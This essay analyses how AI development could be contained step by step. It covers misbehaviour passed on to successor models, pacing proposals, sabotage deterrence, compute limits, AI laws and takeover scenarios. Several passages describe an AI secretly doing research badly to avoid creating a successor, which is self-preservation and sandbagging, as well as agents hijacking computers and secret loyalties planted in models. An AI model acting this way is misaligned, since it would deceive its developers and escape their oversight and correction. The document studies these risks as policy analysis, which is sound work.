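Fixing faults faster has a limited effect, because developers can only fix what they have found. Even an extremely high rate of repair leaves the uncooperative share at about 8%. If people reduced today's share but changed nothing else, it would eventually reach the same level as it would have without the reduction. This counts against the idea that it is enough to get one generation right and let it look after the rest.

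The estimates are very uncertain, so EleutherAI also ran the model with many other values. About 35% of these runs ended well. Among runs where observed misbehaviour was no higher than today's when AI was contributing as much to AI development as people, 60% ended well, compared with 29% of runs where it was higher. But for every run that ended well, there was one that ended badly with almost the same observed misbehaviour, so a clean record never shows that development is safe.

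The central result depends on the pessimistic assumption that all misbehaviour tends to reproduce itself in later systems. EleutherAI says this isn't true today but expects it to become more true. If only a tenth of misbehaviour did so, the uncooperative share would settle at about 1.5%. In the model, people also keep the same policy when things get worse, which leaves out stopping, the ratchet's main safeguard. The model is more useful for comparing remedies than for predicting what will happen.

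### Whether AI helps safety as much as capability

Raising capability step by step relies on each controlled system to help check the next. Carlsmith argues for this in an essay on "AI for AI safety". AI can speed up capability research, which produces more capable systems that speed it up further. AI can also speed up alignment research, strengthen computer security and watch for misbehaviour. This makes it safe to use more capable systems, which can do still more safety work. If only capability research benefits from AI labour, it will probably soon produce systems that nobody can control.

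Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot" in which AI systems are capable enough to radically improve safety but unable to disempower humanity, given the precautions people take. If developers can slow down for only a limited time, the sweet spot may be the best time to do so. But it may not exist, or development may pass through it too quickly. People may also be unable to get honest work out of the systems, which could sabotage safety research in ways that are hard to detect.

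Lermen argues that capability research is easier to automate than alignment research. A program either passes its tests or fails them, so an AI doing this research can try thousands of ideas and keep the ones that score best. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, the best score rose from about 20% in 2024 to over 85% by early 2026. Honesty and corrigibility have no comparable score, and researchers still disagree about how to define them.

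Another obstacle is the amount of work people would have to review. Lermen estimates that 10,000 AI researchers writing 1,000 tokens a second would produce about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading full time could read about 100 million words a day, or roughly one ten-thousandth of that. They would have to rely on summaries by other AI systems, and one purpose of alignment research is to establish whether such systems are trustworthy.

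Lermen's argument is stronger for alignment than for containment, because people can test much of containment with machine-checked proofs and planted misbehaviour. AI labour may therefore improve containment faster than it improves understanding of a model's dispositions. This would help more with the early steps of the ratchet than with the later ones, where people expect to rely on those dispositions. If Lermen is right, Carlsmith's strategy needs slower capability research, since safety research would otherwise fall behind even with AI's help.

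#### Salib's argument that AI would hold back

Capable systems might slow the process themselves. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, points out that a more capable successor could have goals that conflict with those of the system that built it, and could take that system's resources or destroy it. A system that can improve itself therefore has the same reason as people to be wary of superintelligence.

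Such a system's behaviour depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising this danger, and aligning a successor with its own goals. Salib expects it to recognise the danger fairly early, because people can already do so, and to solve alignment late, because that problem has defeated people so far. Progress would then level off for a while at about human ability, at least if the choice were left to the systems. Salib also argues that AI systems could cooperate more easily than people can to avoid an arms race among themselves.

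No such plateau is visible so far. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported fast gains in the abilities most useful for AI research. This doesn't refute Salib, because companies, not their models, still decide whether to build a successor. But even if Salib's argument is right, it gives little comfort, because a model that secretly did its research badly to prevent a successor would be resisting its developer's control. And once a misaligned model learned how to align a successor with its own goals, it would lose its reason to hold back and could deliberately pass on its faults.

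### How fast the steps are coming

A language model first learns to predict text, in a stage called pretraining, and its pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, analyses OpenAI's published figures for 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same unseen sample of the company's own code. From 2022 to early 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since February 2026 it has fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. A developer that needed one check a year at the old pace would now need one about every seven weeks to keep the same fall in loss between checks.

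Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation. OpenAI's figures are compatible with this but don't establish it. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a forum user suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary human research at once. Progress from such a catch-up would not continue at the same rate.

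Broader measures of capability also don't show the same break in the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. A post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic each roughly doubled their pace once, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. If so, Anthropic's increase might be a delayed result of training models to reason at length rather than of AI doing research.

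Outsiders can't easily tell how much AI systems are speeding up AI research. METR examined internal evidence at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. When capability is raised step by step, knowing the cause of the acceleration is mainly useful for predicting the next steps. A large step is hard to check regardless of whether people or AI systems did the research behind it.

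### Waiting between steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for slower progress in capabilities so that safety work could keep up, citing the faster pace of progress and the Hugging Face break-in. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similarly misaligned group of more capable agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. The essay proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on standards and limits, and that governments seek wider coordination. An extra year or two spent on alignment before critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

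*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a limit on the pace of the frontier as a whole. The speed limit would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

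Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. For two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. It can still use the model for safety research, which gives that research the kind of head start that Carlsmith's strategy needs. *AI: Dario's "Pacing 2.0"* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company is also delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks.

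The waits would delay superintelligence less than they seem to. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added them to a forecasting model and found that a 60-day wait for each new model would cause a total delay of about four months, and a 14-day wait would cause a delay of 37 days. The delay would be short because research would continue during each wait with the previous model, which is only slightly less capable. The result depends on one forecasting model, but the reasoning is sound, and the delay is well short of the extra year or two that Amodei wanted.

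Critics also doubt that a year or two would be enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and favours pausing AI research as soon as possible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts without argument that careful work and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable.

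#### What a developer could learn in 60 to 90 days

Several of the incidents of 2026 went undetected for between 54 days and about seven months. A 14-day wait would have ended before anyone found them, and even a 90-day wait would have ended before the longest-hidden one was found. But the delays were long partly because nobody was looking. Once Anthropic searched its records, it found three incidents within a day. A developer's actions during the wait therefore matter at least as much as the length of the wait.

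Sixty days is enough time to run a great many automated tests. In its hacking exercises, Anthropic first found serious misbehavior in one of every 23,500 runs. At that rate, about 70,000 runs would give a developer a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The developer could also repeat its tests of the sandbox and the monitors with the new model.

The rule keeps the new model out of capability research, so it also delays evidence about how the model behaves when doing that work. The developer already knows the results of some old research projects, so it could get some of this evidence by giving those projects to the model and checking its work for hidden faults or withheld findings. It could also run its newest audits on older models. EleutherAI found signs in Anthropic's published results that newer audits uncover more misbehaviour in the same model. If the newest audits still uncover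 more than earlier ones did, the new model probably has faults that today's audits miss. If they no longer uncover more, the developer has some reason to trust them, though the audits may just have stopped improving.

Some evidence takes longer to gather. Researchers learn little from repeating tests on a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. Nobody can observe a model's influence on its successors until the successors exist. Methods for reading a model's intentions from its internal activity might help with both problems, but developing them could take years.

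#### Waiting for a result

A waiting period by itself ends on a set date, whatever the tests have found. To work as a check, it must be possible to extend when the results are bad. Amodei's proposed legislation would partly provide for this by giving the government power to block risky training.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed something closer to the ratchet. Laboratories would agree on shared limits, measured partly by pretraining loss, and none would pass a limit before it had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring how its AI behaves (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes shared measures but points out that pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve problems.

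That omission is serious. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that, among models with published weights, capability at a fixed pretraining loss has risen about 52% as fast as capability at the frontier. If the same holds for the leading companies' models, a limit on loss alone would at most halve the speed of progress. The limits would therefore have to cover what the finished model can do, which Kinniment and colleagues report is getting harder to measure. The milestones for oversight are even harder to define. A laboratory could require, for example, that its monitors catch 99% of planted misbehaviour, but it would have to set that threshold before seeing the results, when it had less reason to choose one its new model would pass.

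## What containment would require of rival companies and states

A developer that waits for evidence before taking its next step restrains only its own systems. If its rivals continue, a less careful company may soon reach the same level of capability with weaker safeguards. Containing AI in general therefore requires something that makes the others hold back too. The main candidates are threats of sabotage, a verified international limit, and national laws backed by companies' promises.

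### How much time one developer can buy

If a leading company stopped today and everyone else kept their pace, models with published weights would catch up within 3 to 12 months, based on Casper and colleagues' estimate of the current gap. Other private companies would probably catch up sooner. A 3-month lead would leave just about enough time for the 60 to 90 day wait that Amodei proposes, but even a 12-month lead would be too short for the extra year or two of alignment work that Amodei also wanted.

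In an essay on what he calls capability restraint, Carlsmith describes using up a lead in this way as "burning" it. A company can do this without anyone else's agreement, but if every company races for a lead to burn later, nobody's lead will be long. A company could also drop out of the race and publish safety research for the others to use, but the companies still racing would keep creating the risk.

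These estimates assume that followers keep their pace when the leader stops. They might slow down, because they learn partly from the leader, or speed up as AI takes over more of their research. The gap in chips may also be much wider than the gap in models. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China's chip makers are probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent was defending American export limits at the time, but if his estimate is roughly right, control over chips could provide more time than one company's restraint.

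### Why nobody can recall published weights

When a company publishes a model's weights, every download is a complete copy that works without further contact with the company. Deleting the original file prevents new downloads from that site but doesn't affect existing copies. Downloading the weights takes only hours on a fast connection, so if the company changes its mind after a day, others will already have copies.

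When a company releases a model's weights, its monitors and off switch don't work on the copies other people run, just as they don't work on stolen copies. Anyone who has the weights can also retrain the model to remove its refusals, which takes far less computing power than the original training. If somebody discovers a dangerous ability a month after release, the company can publish a safer version, but people can keep using the old one.

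Supporters of publishing model weights argue that advanced AI helps defenders more than attackers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, reject this for biological weapons and for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where they think attackers have a strong advantage. Open models do help outside researchers, who need a model's weights to study its internal activity. But a developer can't withdraw weights once they are published, so it has to do all its checking beforehand. After that, the only thing left to restrict is hardware, because running many copies of a large model takes many chips.

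### Whether rivals have a reason to hold back

Carlsmith argues that the AI race may be closer to a stag hunt, a game in which each side prefers to cooperate as long as the other does. People often describe the race instead as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

Carlsmith's example has two countries. If the first country builds superintelligence alone, there is a 50% chance of human extinction. If its rival does, the chance is 60%. If neither rushes, it is 10%. To compare the outcomes, suppose the first country values a world that it leads at 1, a world that its rival leads at 0.5, a world that neither dominates at 0.75, and extinction at 0. Suppose also that if both rush, each is equally likely to finish first. The first country can then expect these values:

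| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Country holds back** | 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 |
| **Country rushes** | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | (0.5 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.35 |

A country should do what it expects its rival to do, whether that is rushing or holding back. Either pattern can sustain itself, so a government that announces its rival will never cooperate may help make that true.

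The result depends on how much each side fears the other. Suppose the country values a world it leads at 1, a rival-led world at v, and a shared world halfway between the two. Holding back together is then worth 0.9 × (1 + v)/2, which is better than rushing alone only if v is above about 0.11. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which Hendrycks and colleagues recall, implies a v below zero. They worry that the same reasoning could lead officials to accept a greater than 10% risk of losing control. By comparison, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of the first atomic bomb igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

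Leaders who think the danger is small also have little reason to hold back. In September, President Trump described AI as a race with a winner, a loser and no second place. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that he was also reluctant to cooperate much with China while the United States was ahead. If a government sees the race this way, containment would require changing either its beliefs or its incentives.

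### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose using threats to change the incentives. Their model is mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. In the AI version, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, any state that seeks dominance through AI can expect its rivals to disable the project. Rivals would have reason to do so whether they expected the state to lose control of its AI or to keep control and use it against them. Hendrycks and colleagues think the major powers are already close to this situation and that no treaty is needed to create it.

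They describe a ladder of increasingly serious measures:

| Level | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading a developer's internal messages, or breaking into its employees' phones |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing weights, degrading a training run, making chips fail more often |
| Open cyberattack | Disrupting a data centre or its power plant, deleting code |
| Physical attack | Striking a data centre or its power plant |
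| Wider hostilities | Attacking many data centres, or threatening targets unrelated to AI |

The threat is credible only if data centres remain vulnerable. At present, nobody can defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Building underground would take three to five times as long and could cost several hundred billion dollars, and spies and hackers could still get in. Hendrycks and colleagues nevertheless recommend that states agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. They also want states to make the escalation ladder common knowledge, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a war, and to build data centres far from cities.

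Carlsmith writes that at a glance such a regime seems "dangerously unstable", partly because it works only as long as nobody develops an effective defence against sabotage. But Carlsmith sees a serious advantage in that it could arise from existing rivalries without anyone organising it.

Detection seems an even greater difficulty. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a state would have to sabotage an AI project before it succeeded, based on an estimate of what the project was about to do. The most alarming activity is fully automated AI research, which might take place in the same buildings as an ordinary chatbot service. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that such research could compress ten years of progress into one. If a foreign intelligence service took 54 days to notice it, as long as OpenAI took to discover what its own agents were doing online, the service would miss what would normally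 be about a year and a half of progress. A government that fears this has a reason to strike early, on weak evidence.

Inspection might reduce this problem. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a state facing sabotage has a reason to let its rivals inspect its data centres, so that they don't attack harmless ones. But some measures on the ladder could make containment harder. Stealing a model's weights creates another copy to contain. Secretly corrupting a training run might leave a rival with a model that is still powerful but less predictable. The rival's engineers might not notice, because they expect training runs to vary.

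### A verified international limit

Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the abilities it would ban and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, has tried to design an agreement that doesn't depend on trust. Its proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025), describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt the development of more capable AI while keeping current applications available.

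The agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations and require monitoring of those that use more than 10<sup>22</sup>. Common estimates put the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about twenty times the upper limit. Owners of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep it in a registered facility, where inspectors could check how it was used.

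The size of the clusters that owners could keep unregistered matters because someone could use one for secret training. An H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at its peak, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. Sixteen of them would therefore take

10<sup>24</sup> / (16 × 4 × 10<sup>14</sup>) ≈ 1.6 × 10<sup>8</sup> seconds,

or about five years, to reach the limit. But a hidden cluster of some 320 chips could do it in three months, and it would be far smaller than the data centres that satellites can easily find. Inspectors would therefore need to know where the chips are, not just where the large buildings are.

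#### Finding the chips

Only a few companies can make advanced chips or the machines that produce them, so a coalition could record new chips as they leave the factory, track their sales, and compare the records with what inspectors find. The chips could also help inspectors verify where they are. If a chip signs its replies to a trusted server with a secret key, the delay limits how far away it can be, because no signal travels faster than light. A reply within 2 milliseconds means the chip is at most 300 kilometres from the server. Carlsmith mentions other proposals by Aguirre, including chips that connect only to approved partners and chips that count the work they do.

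Chips bought before the agreement would be harder to trace, and someone might tamper with the new ones. Inspectors would also need help from intelligence agencies and from employees willing to report violations. If a government expelled the inspectors, the other governments would have to resort to sanctions or force. Carlsmith suggests placing approved data centres where other parties could attack them if the agreement broke down. That would make the agreement rely partly on deterrence.

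#### Better algorithms

A limit on computing power also weakens as researchers learn to get the same performance from less of it. According to an estimate that Carlsmith cites, the computing power needed for a given level of performance has halved about every 8 months. If the leaders paused and this trend continued, a secret project with a tenth of their computing power would catch up after log<sub>2</sub> 10 × 8 ≈ 27 months, and one with a hundredth after about 53 months. The halving time could plausibly be from 5 to 14 months, so the first figure could be from about 17 to 47 months.

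Algorithmic progress might slow during a halt, because researchers need chips to test new algorithms, or it might speed up if AI systems did the research. To keep the same capability out of reach, the coalition would have to keep lowering the limit. At the estimated rate of progress, a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations would have to fall to about 10<sup>23</sup> after two years. Scher and colleagues would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence, but a research ban is much harder to verify than a limit on hardware. Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing the most dangerous systems for at least a few years, but perhaps not for decades.

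#### Starting again

The controllable ratchet also requires a way for the coalition to approve the next step. Within one country, a company can show its safety case to a regulator that keeps its secrets, but an inspector shared between rivals might be working for the other side. Carlsmith notes that if the United States had to reveal its methods to an international body with Chinese staff, it would expect the methods to leak, and any secret project could then use them.

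AI systems might eventually do some of the inspecting. Hendrycks and colleagues describe verifiers that would examine code inside a data centre and report only whether it complied with the rules. Both sides would have to trust the verifier, though, which might itself be a capable AI system whose honesty nobody can fully check. A complete halt may be easier to verify than a controlled advance because it avoids this problem: nobody has to approve anything. But a halt would be harder to sustain if it offered no route to the benefits of safer systems.

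### National laws and voluntary commitments

Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic about domestic regulation because national governments can already make companies within their borders comply. An AI regulator could approve safety cases while the companies continued to compete, just as an aviation authority certifies aircraft without building them, but no American law yet requires such approval.

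California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that they must also publish frameworks but will have only 72 hours to report an incident. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

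These laws mainly give outsiders better information. They don't set a maximum level of capability or make a company wait for approval before training a stronger model. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the New York law covers. Reporting deadlines can't help much while the developer is unaware of an incident, as Anthropic was for about seven months in one case. Audits are more promising, because an auditor can look for problems the company has missed.

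#### The White House commitment

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary agreement called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and to give oversight staff enough power to do their work. They also promised to work to keep their models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). An independent auditor will assess each company's controls, and a committee of the company's own board will review the auditor's reports.

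Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it. He was considering a board of about ten people to oversee AI safety, and the agreement says it may later make sense to turn the steps into law. Yet earlier the same day, he had promised that the government would not limit AI development.

Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. The commitment could still be useful if it brings every signatory up to the standard of the most careful one. But each company judges itself, and none of the steps limits the pace of development, so a company under pressure from a rival can keep the promise and continue to race. Duball also cites a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face break-in.

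Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argues that only regulation, strong legal liability and a change in the race can reduce the risks. Liability doesn't necessarily require a new law. In a class action over the Hugging Face incident, the plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of violating California's computer fraud law and argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence. If courts agree, developers would have a financial reason to contain their agents, although damages can't compensate for a catastrophe.

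### What the United States and China have agreed

Neither the United States nor China can use its laws to stop the other's laboratories from training models at home. Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI twice in the autumn of 2026. After their September summit in Washington, both governments said they would set up a channel for handling AI incidents, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports. The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

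Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports.

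The next day, Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions made with AI. AsiaOne quotes two versions of this from the interview, one that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes and another that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The second version would let AI make many smaller decisions, such as choosing a target during an operation a person had already approved.

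Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that this agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how it would work. Without an agreed text, "major operation" has no definition and inspectors have nothing to check. The agreement also concerns the use of AI in war, so even if both countries kept to it, it wouldn't slow the training of more capable models or require anyone to contain them.

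If agents from an American laboratory broke into Chinese systems, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a quick explanation through an incident channel might prevent China from treating the break-in as a deliberate attack. Regular contact could also help each side judge whether the other would hold back, which is especially important in a stag hunt. But the channel would help manage failures of containment, and the two countries have not yet agreed on how to prevent them.

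### Building the brakes before deciding to use them

Governments can prepare to slow AI development before they agree that it should slow down. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, calls this "building the brakes". Safety research takes time, and in some realistic scenarios people would survive only if they took more time for it than a race allows. Someone who accepts that such scenarios are possible but opposes any means of slowing down has, in effect, no plan for them.

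The preparation would include registering chips, training inspectors, and deciding what evidence would justify starting or ending a halt. Much of this could take years, but evidence that a halt is needed might arrive only months before it must begin. Carlsmith has in mind something close to a controllable ratchet for the whole world, rather than a single long pause. The restraints would apply again at each new level of capability, and developers could continue if they met a set standard.

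#### The cost of delay

If safe superintelligence could cure most diseases, more people would die for every year it was delayed. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. Carlsmith also assumes a 0.1% yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from other causes, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Even if superintelligence eliminated both dangers, another year of delay would be worthwhile as long as it reduced the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point.

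Suppose the first year of extra safety research would cut that risk from 20% to 15%. That 5-point reduction is more than six times the 0.75% of people who would die during that year. If a later year would cut the risk only from 3% to 2.8%, the 0.2-point reduction would not justify the delay for people alive now, though it might for someone concerned mainly with future generations. The calculation therefore favours a delay of some years over an indefinite one, and it counts against requiring proof of complete safety before development resumes. The case for delay would weaken if the world became more dangerous during the halt, for example because published models made biological weapons easier to create.

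#### The advantage to those who defect

Restraint by some companies or states could also help those that don't hold back. Carlsmith worries that democracies might give up a lead to authoritarian governments, which could then use AI to gain lasting power, and thinks that AI safety advocates have been too reluctant to admit this trade-off. A halt that kept everyone at their current level would avoid it in principle, but in practice the leader has the most to lose, since a rival can use the time to catch up through better algorithms or stolen secrets.

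This objection is stronger against a halt than against preparing for one. A country loses little of its lead by registering its chips, and it can agree to halt only if its rivals are verified to have halted too. But even registration and inspection reveal something about where a country's most valuable computers are and how it uses them.

#### Dangerous powers of enforcement

The power to stop AI development everywhere could itself do great harm. Inspecting large data centres would be intrusive, but not very different from inspecting nuclear plants. A government would have to watch researchers and their computers all over the world to be highly confident that nobody was secretly working on better algorithms. Carlsmith calls such surveillance "extremely scary". An international body that both approved and ran AI projects would also concentrate power, as would a single country that enforced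 the rules by military superiority.

Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight between independent bodies, making their work transparent, and giving their powers an expiry date. These safeguards are easier to apply to a register of chips than to a secret service that looks for forbidden ideas. The most defensible way to slow AI development is therefore probably to rely on chip controls and aim for a delay of a few years. A halt meant to last for decades would need much more surveillance, because each improvement in algorithms would reduce the number of chips a secret project had to hide.

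## How control of powerful AI could become one actor's power

A government that could stop AI development everywhere would hold dangerous power. So might a company whose safeguards worked perfectly, because someone still decides what a well-controlled system does and when. If the system is far more capable than any rival's, its owner may be able to do things that no competitor, court or electorate can prevent.

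### Four cases

Who would hold power depends on whether people keep control of the most capable AI systems and on how many actors have such a system. An actor can be a company, a government or a small group inside either.

| | One actor is far ahead | Several actors are roughly level |
|---|---|---|
| Control succeeds | That actor holds power, or whoever inside it can give the system orders | The actors share power, and each can use its own AI to check the others |
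| Control fails | The AI system holds power, whatever its developer wanted | The AI systems hold power, and may fight each other or cooperate against people |

Most people would probably fare best if several actors kept control of powerful AI, although anyone without advanced AI would still depend on those who had it. Having several actors may not help once they lose control of their AI. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) imagines that the American and Chinese armed forces both rely on severely misaligned AI. The two systems might have different goals and still cooperate to disempower both governments.

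Failure is also more likely with several actors, because a tighter race leaves less time for safety work. Suppose a single project with a comfortable lead has a 95% chance of keeping control of its AI, while each of four racing projects has a 90% chance. If the four outcomes are independent, the chance that all four projects keep control is 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or about 66%.

If one of four AI systems fails, the result need not be a catastrophe as long as the other three can contain it. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Being Against Handoverism* that the computer scientist Boaz Barak hopes for something similar, with aligned systems staying ahead of misaligned ones and keeping them too weak to endanger the world. But Barak doesn't think the present course leads to that outcome.

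### Why control might favour a single actor

One reason to expect a single winner is that a controlled AI system obeys its controller and could do the work of the soldiers, officials and engineers whose cooperation rulers and executives have always needed. Another is that a small lead in AI research might grow until nobody else's systems could resist the leader's. Someone with all these advantages would have little to fear from subordinates or rivals.

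The need for other people's cooperation has been an important limit on power. The attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991 failed partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how advanced AI could remove this limit. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to that leader. The head of an AI project could give military robots a secret loyalty that every security test missed, and the robots could later take part in a coup. Or a few senior people could keep the best systems for hacking, persuasion and weapons design to themselves.

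People plotting a coup wouldn't have to automate a whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out. An AI model that was secretly loyal to them could also pass on that loyalty if it helped to train its successors.

Executives may come to need fewer people too. Anthropic said Claude already wrote over 90% of the company's codebase in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). Engineers who no longer write the code can still refuse to approve it, but this check weakens if they also stop reading it.

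#### How a lead could widen

Cotra writes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of each other for the last couple of years. Suppose the leader is three months ahead, and progress becomes ten times faster once AI takes over the research. By the time the nearest rival reaches that point, the leader will have made 30 months of progress at the old pace. The rival is still three months behind, but the gap in capability is ten times as large. That gap will grow if progress keeps accelerating, and shrink if the leader runs into limits first.

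Cotra thinks a company with a lead of a few months would have a good chance of quickly developing AI vastly more powerful than its competitors'. If that company were Anthropic, for example, people might have to rely entirely on Claude to protect themselves from Claude. If the company had trained its AI to put the chief executive's orders above the government's, every government agency that used it would in effect employ double agents. The company could also keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened even the American armed forces.

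### How well the argument holds up

AI already does a good deal of AI research, but no company has publicly pulled ahead yet. *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one broad index of capability and trailed it by only three points on another.

These comparisons cover only models the companies have released. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) mentions reports that employees at both companies have questioned whether some internal models could ever be safe to release. A company could therefore have a large lead that doesn't show up in any published comparison.

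Physical bottlenecks would slow some routes to power much more than others. A company with a good design for a drone still needs factories, metals, explosives and months of testing, and other people would notice most of these. Luuk's simulations, in which slow physical tests held back even a superintelligent agent, suggest that producing the drone could take a long time. Hacking and persuasion depend much less on physical production and testing. But a company relying on them would still need data centres, which are large, fixed and easy to cut off from the electricity supply.

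Governments can also use force against AI companies by arresting executives, seizing buildings and forbidding contracts. In 2026, US defence secretary Pete Hegseth sanctioned Anthropic under two supply-chain laws, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. A government would have to know that a company was gaining a lead, and act before it depended on that company's AI for its own defence.

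But state force may only change who the single actor is. One reader of Cotra's essay thinks partial or full nationalisation is much more likely than a company overpowering a state, and expects the executive branch to greatly influence what frontier systems are aligned to. A head of government already commands the police and the army and would need AI mainly to stop their members from refusing orders, while a company would have to build its own forces or take over someone else's. A takeover from inside a government therefore seems the greater danger, and it does not require any company to gain a large lead over the others.

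The first step of the argument, that a controlled system obeys its controller, also assumes a single controller. But nine board members who distrust each other can control a system as fully as one executive can, so controlling a system concentrates power only if the authority to give orders is concentrated too.

### Whether a superintelligence would absorb its owner's power

Aguirre thinks nobody should expect a superintelligence to make them powerful for long. *Control Inversion* argues that as AI becomes more intelligent, general and autonomous, it will act less like a tool that gives people power and will absorb more power itself. The first developer of a superintelligence would soon lose control of it, if it ever had control. A race to build one would therefore defeat its own purpose, because winning would only determine who released an uncontrollable power into the world.

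Cotra and Aguirre can both be right, because their claims may apply at different levels of capability. If a system becomes capable enough for its owner to dominate everyone else before it becomes too capable for the owner to control, then between those two levels the owner can use it to dominate others. If the owner loses control first, no such range exists.

Both levels can change. Better safeguards raise L, so successful research on control can widen the range in which one person could use AI to dominate others. Stronger rivals and better defences raise D and narrow the range. This is a reason to work on raising both levels at once rather than to neglect safeguards, because without them nobody would control a system that capable.

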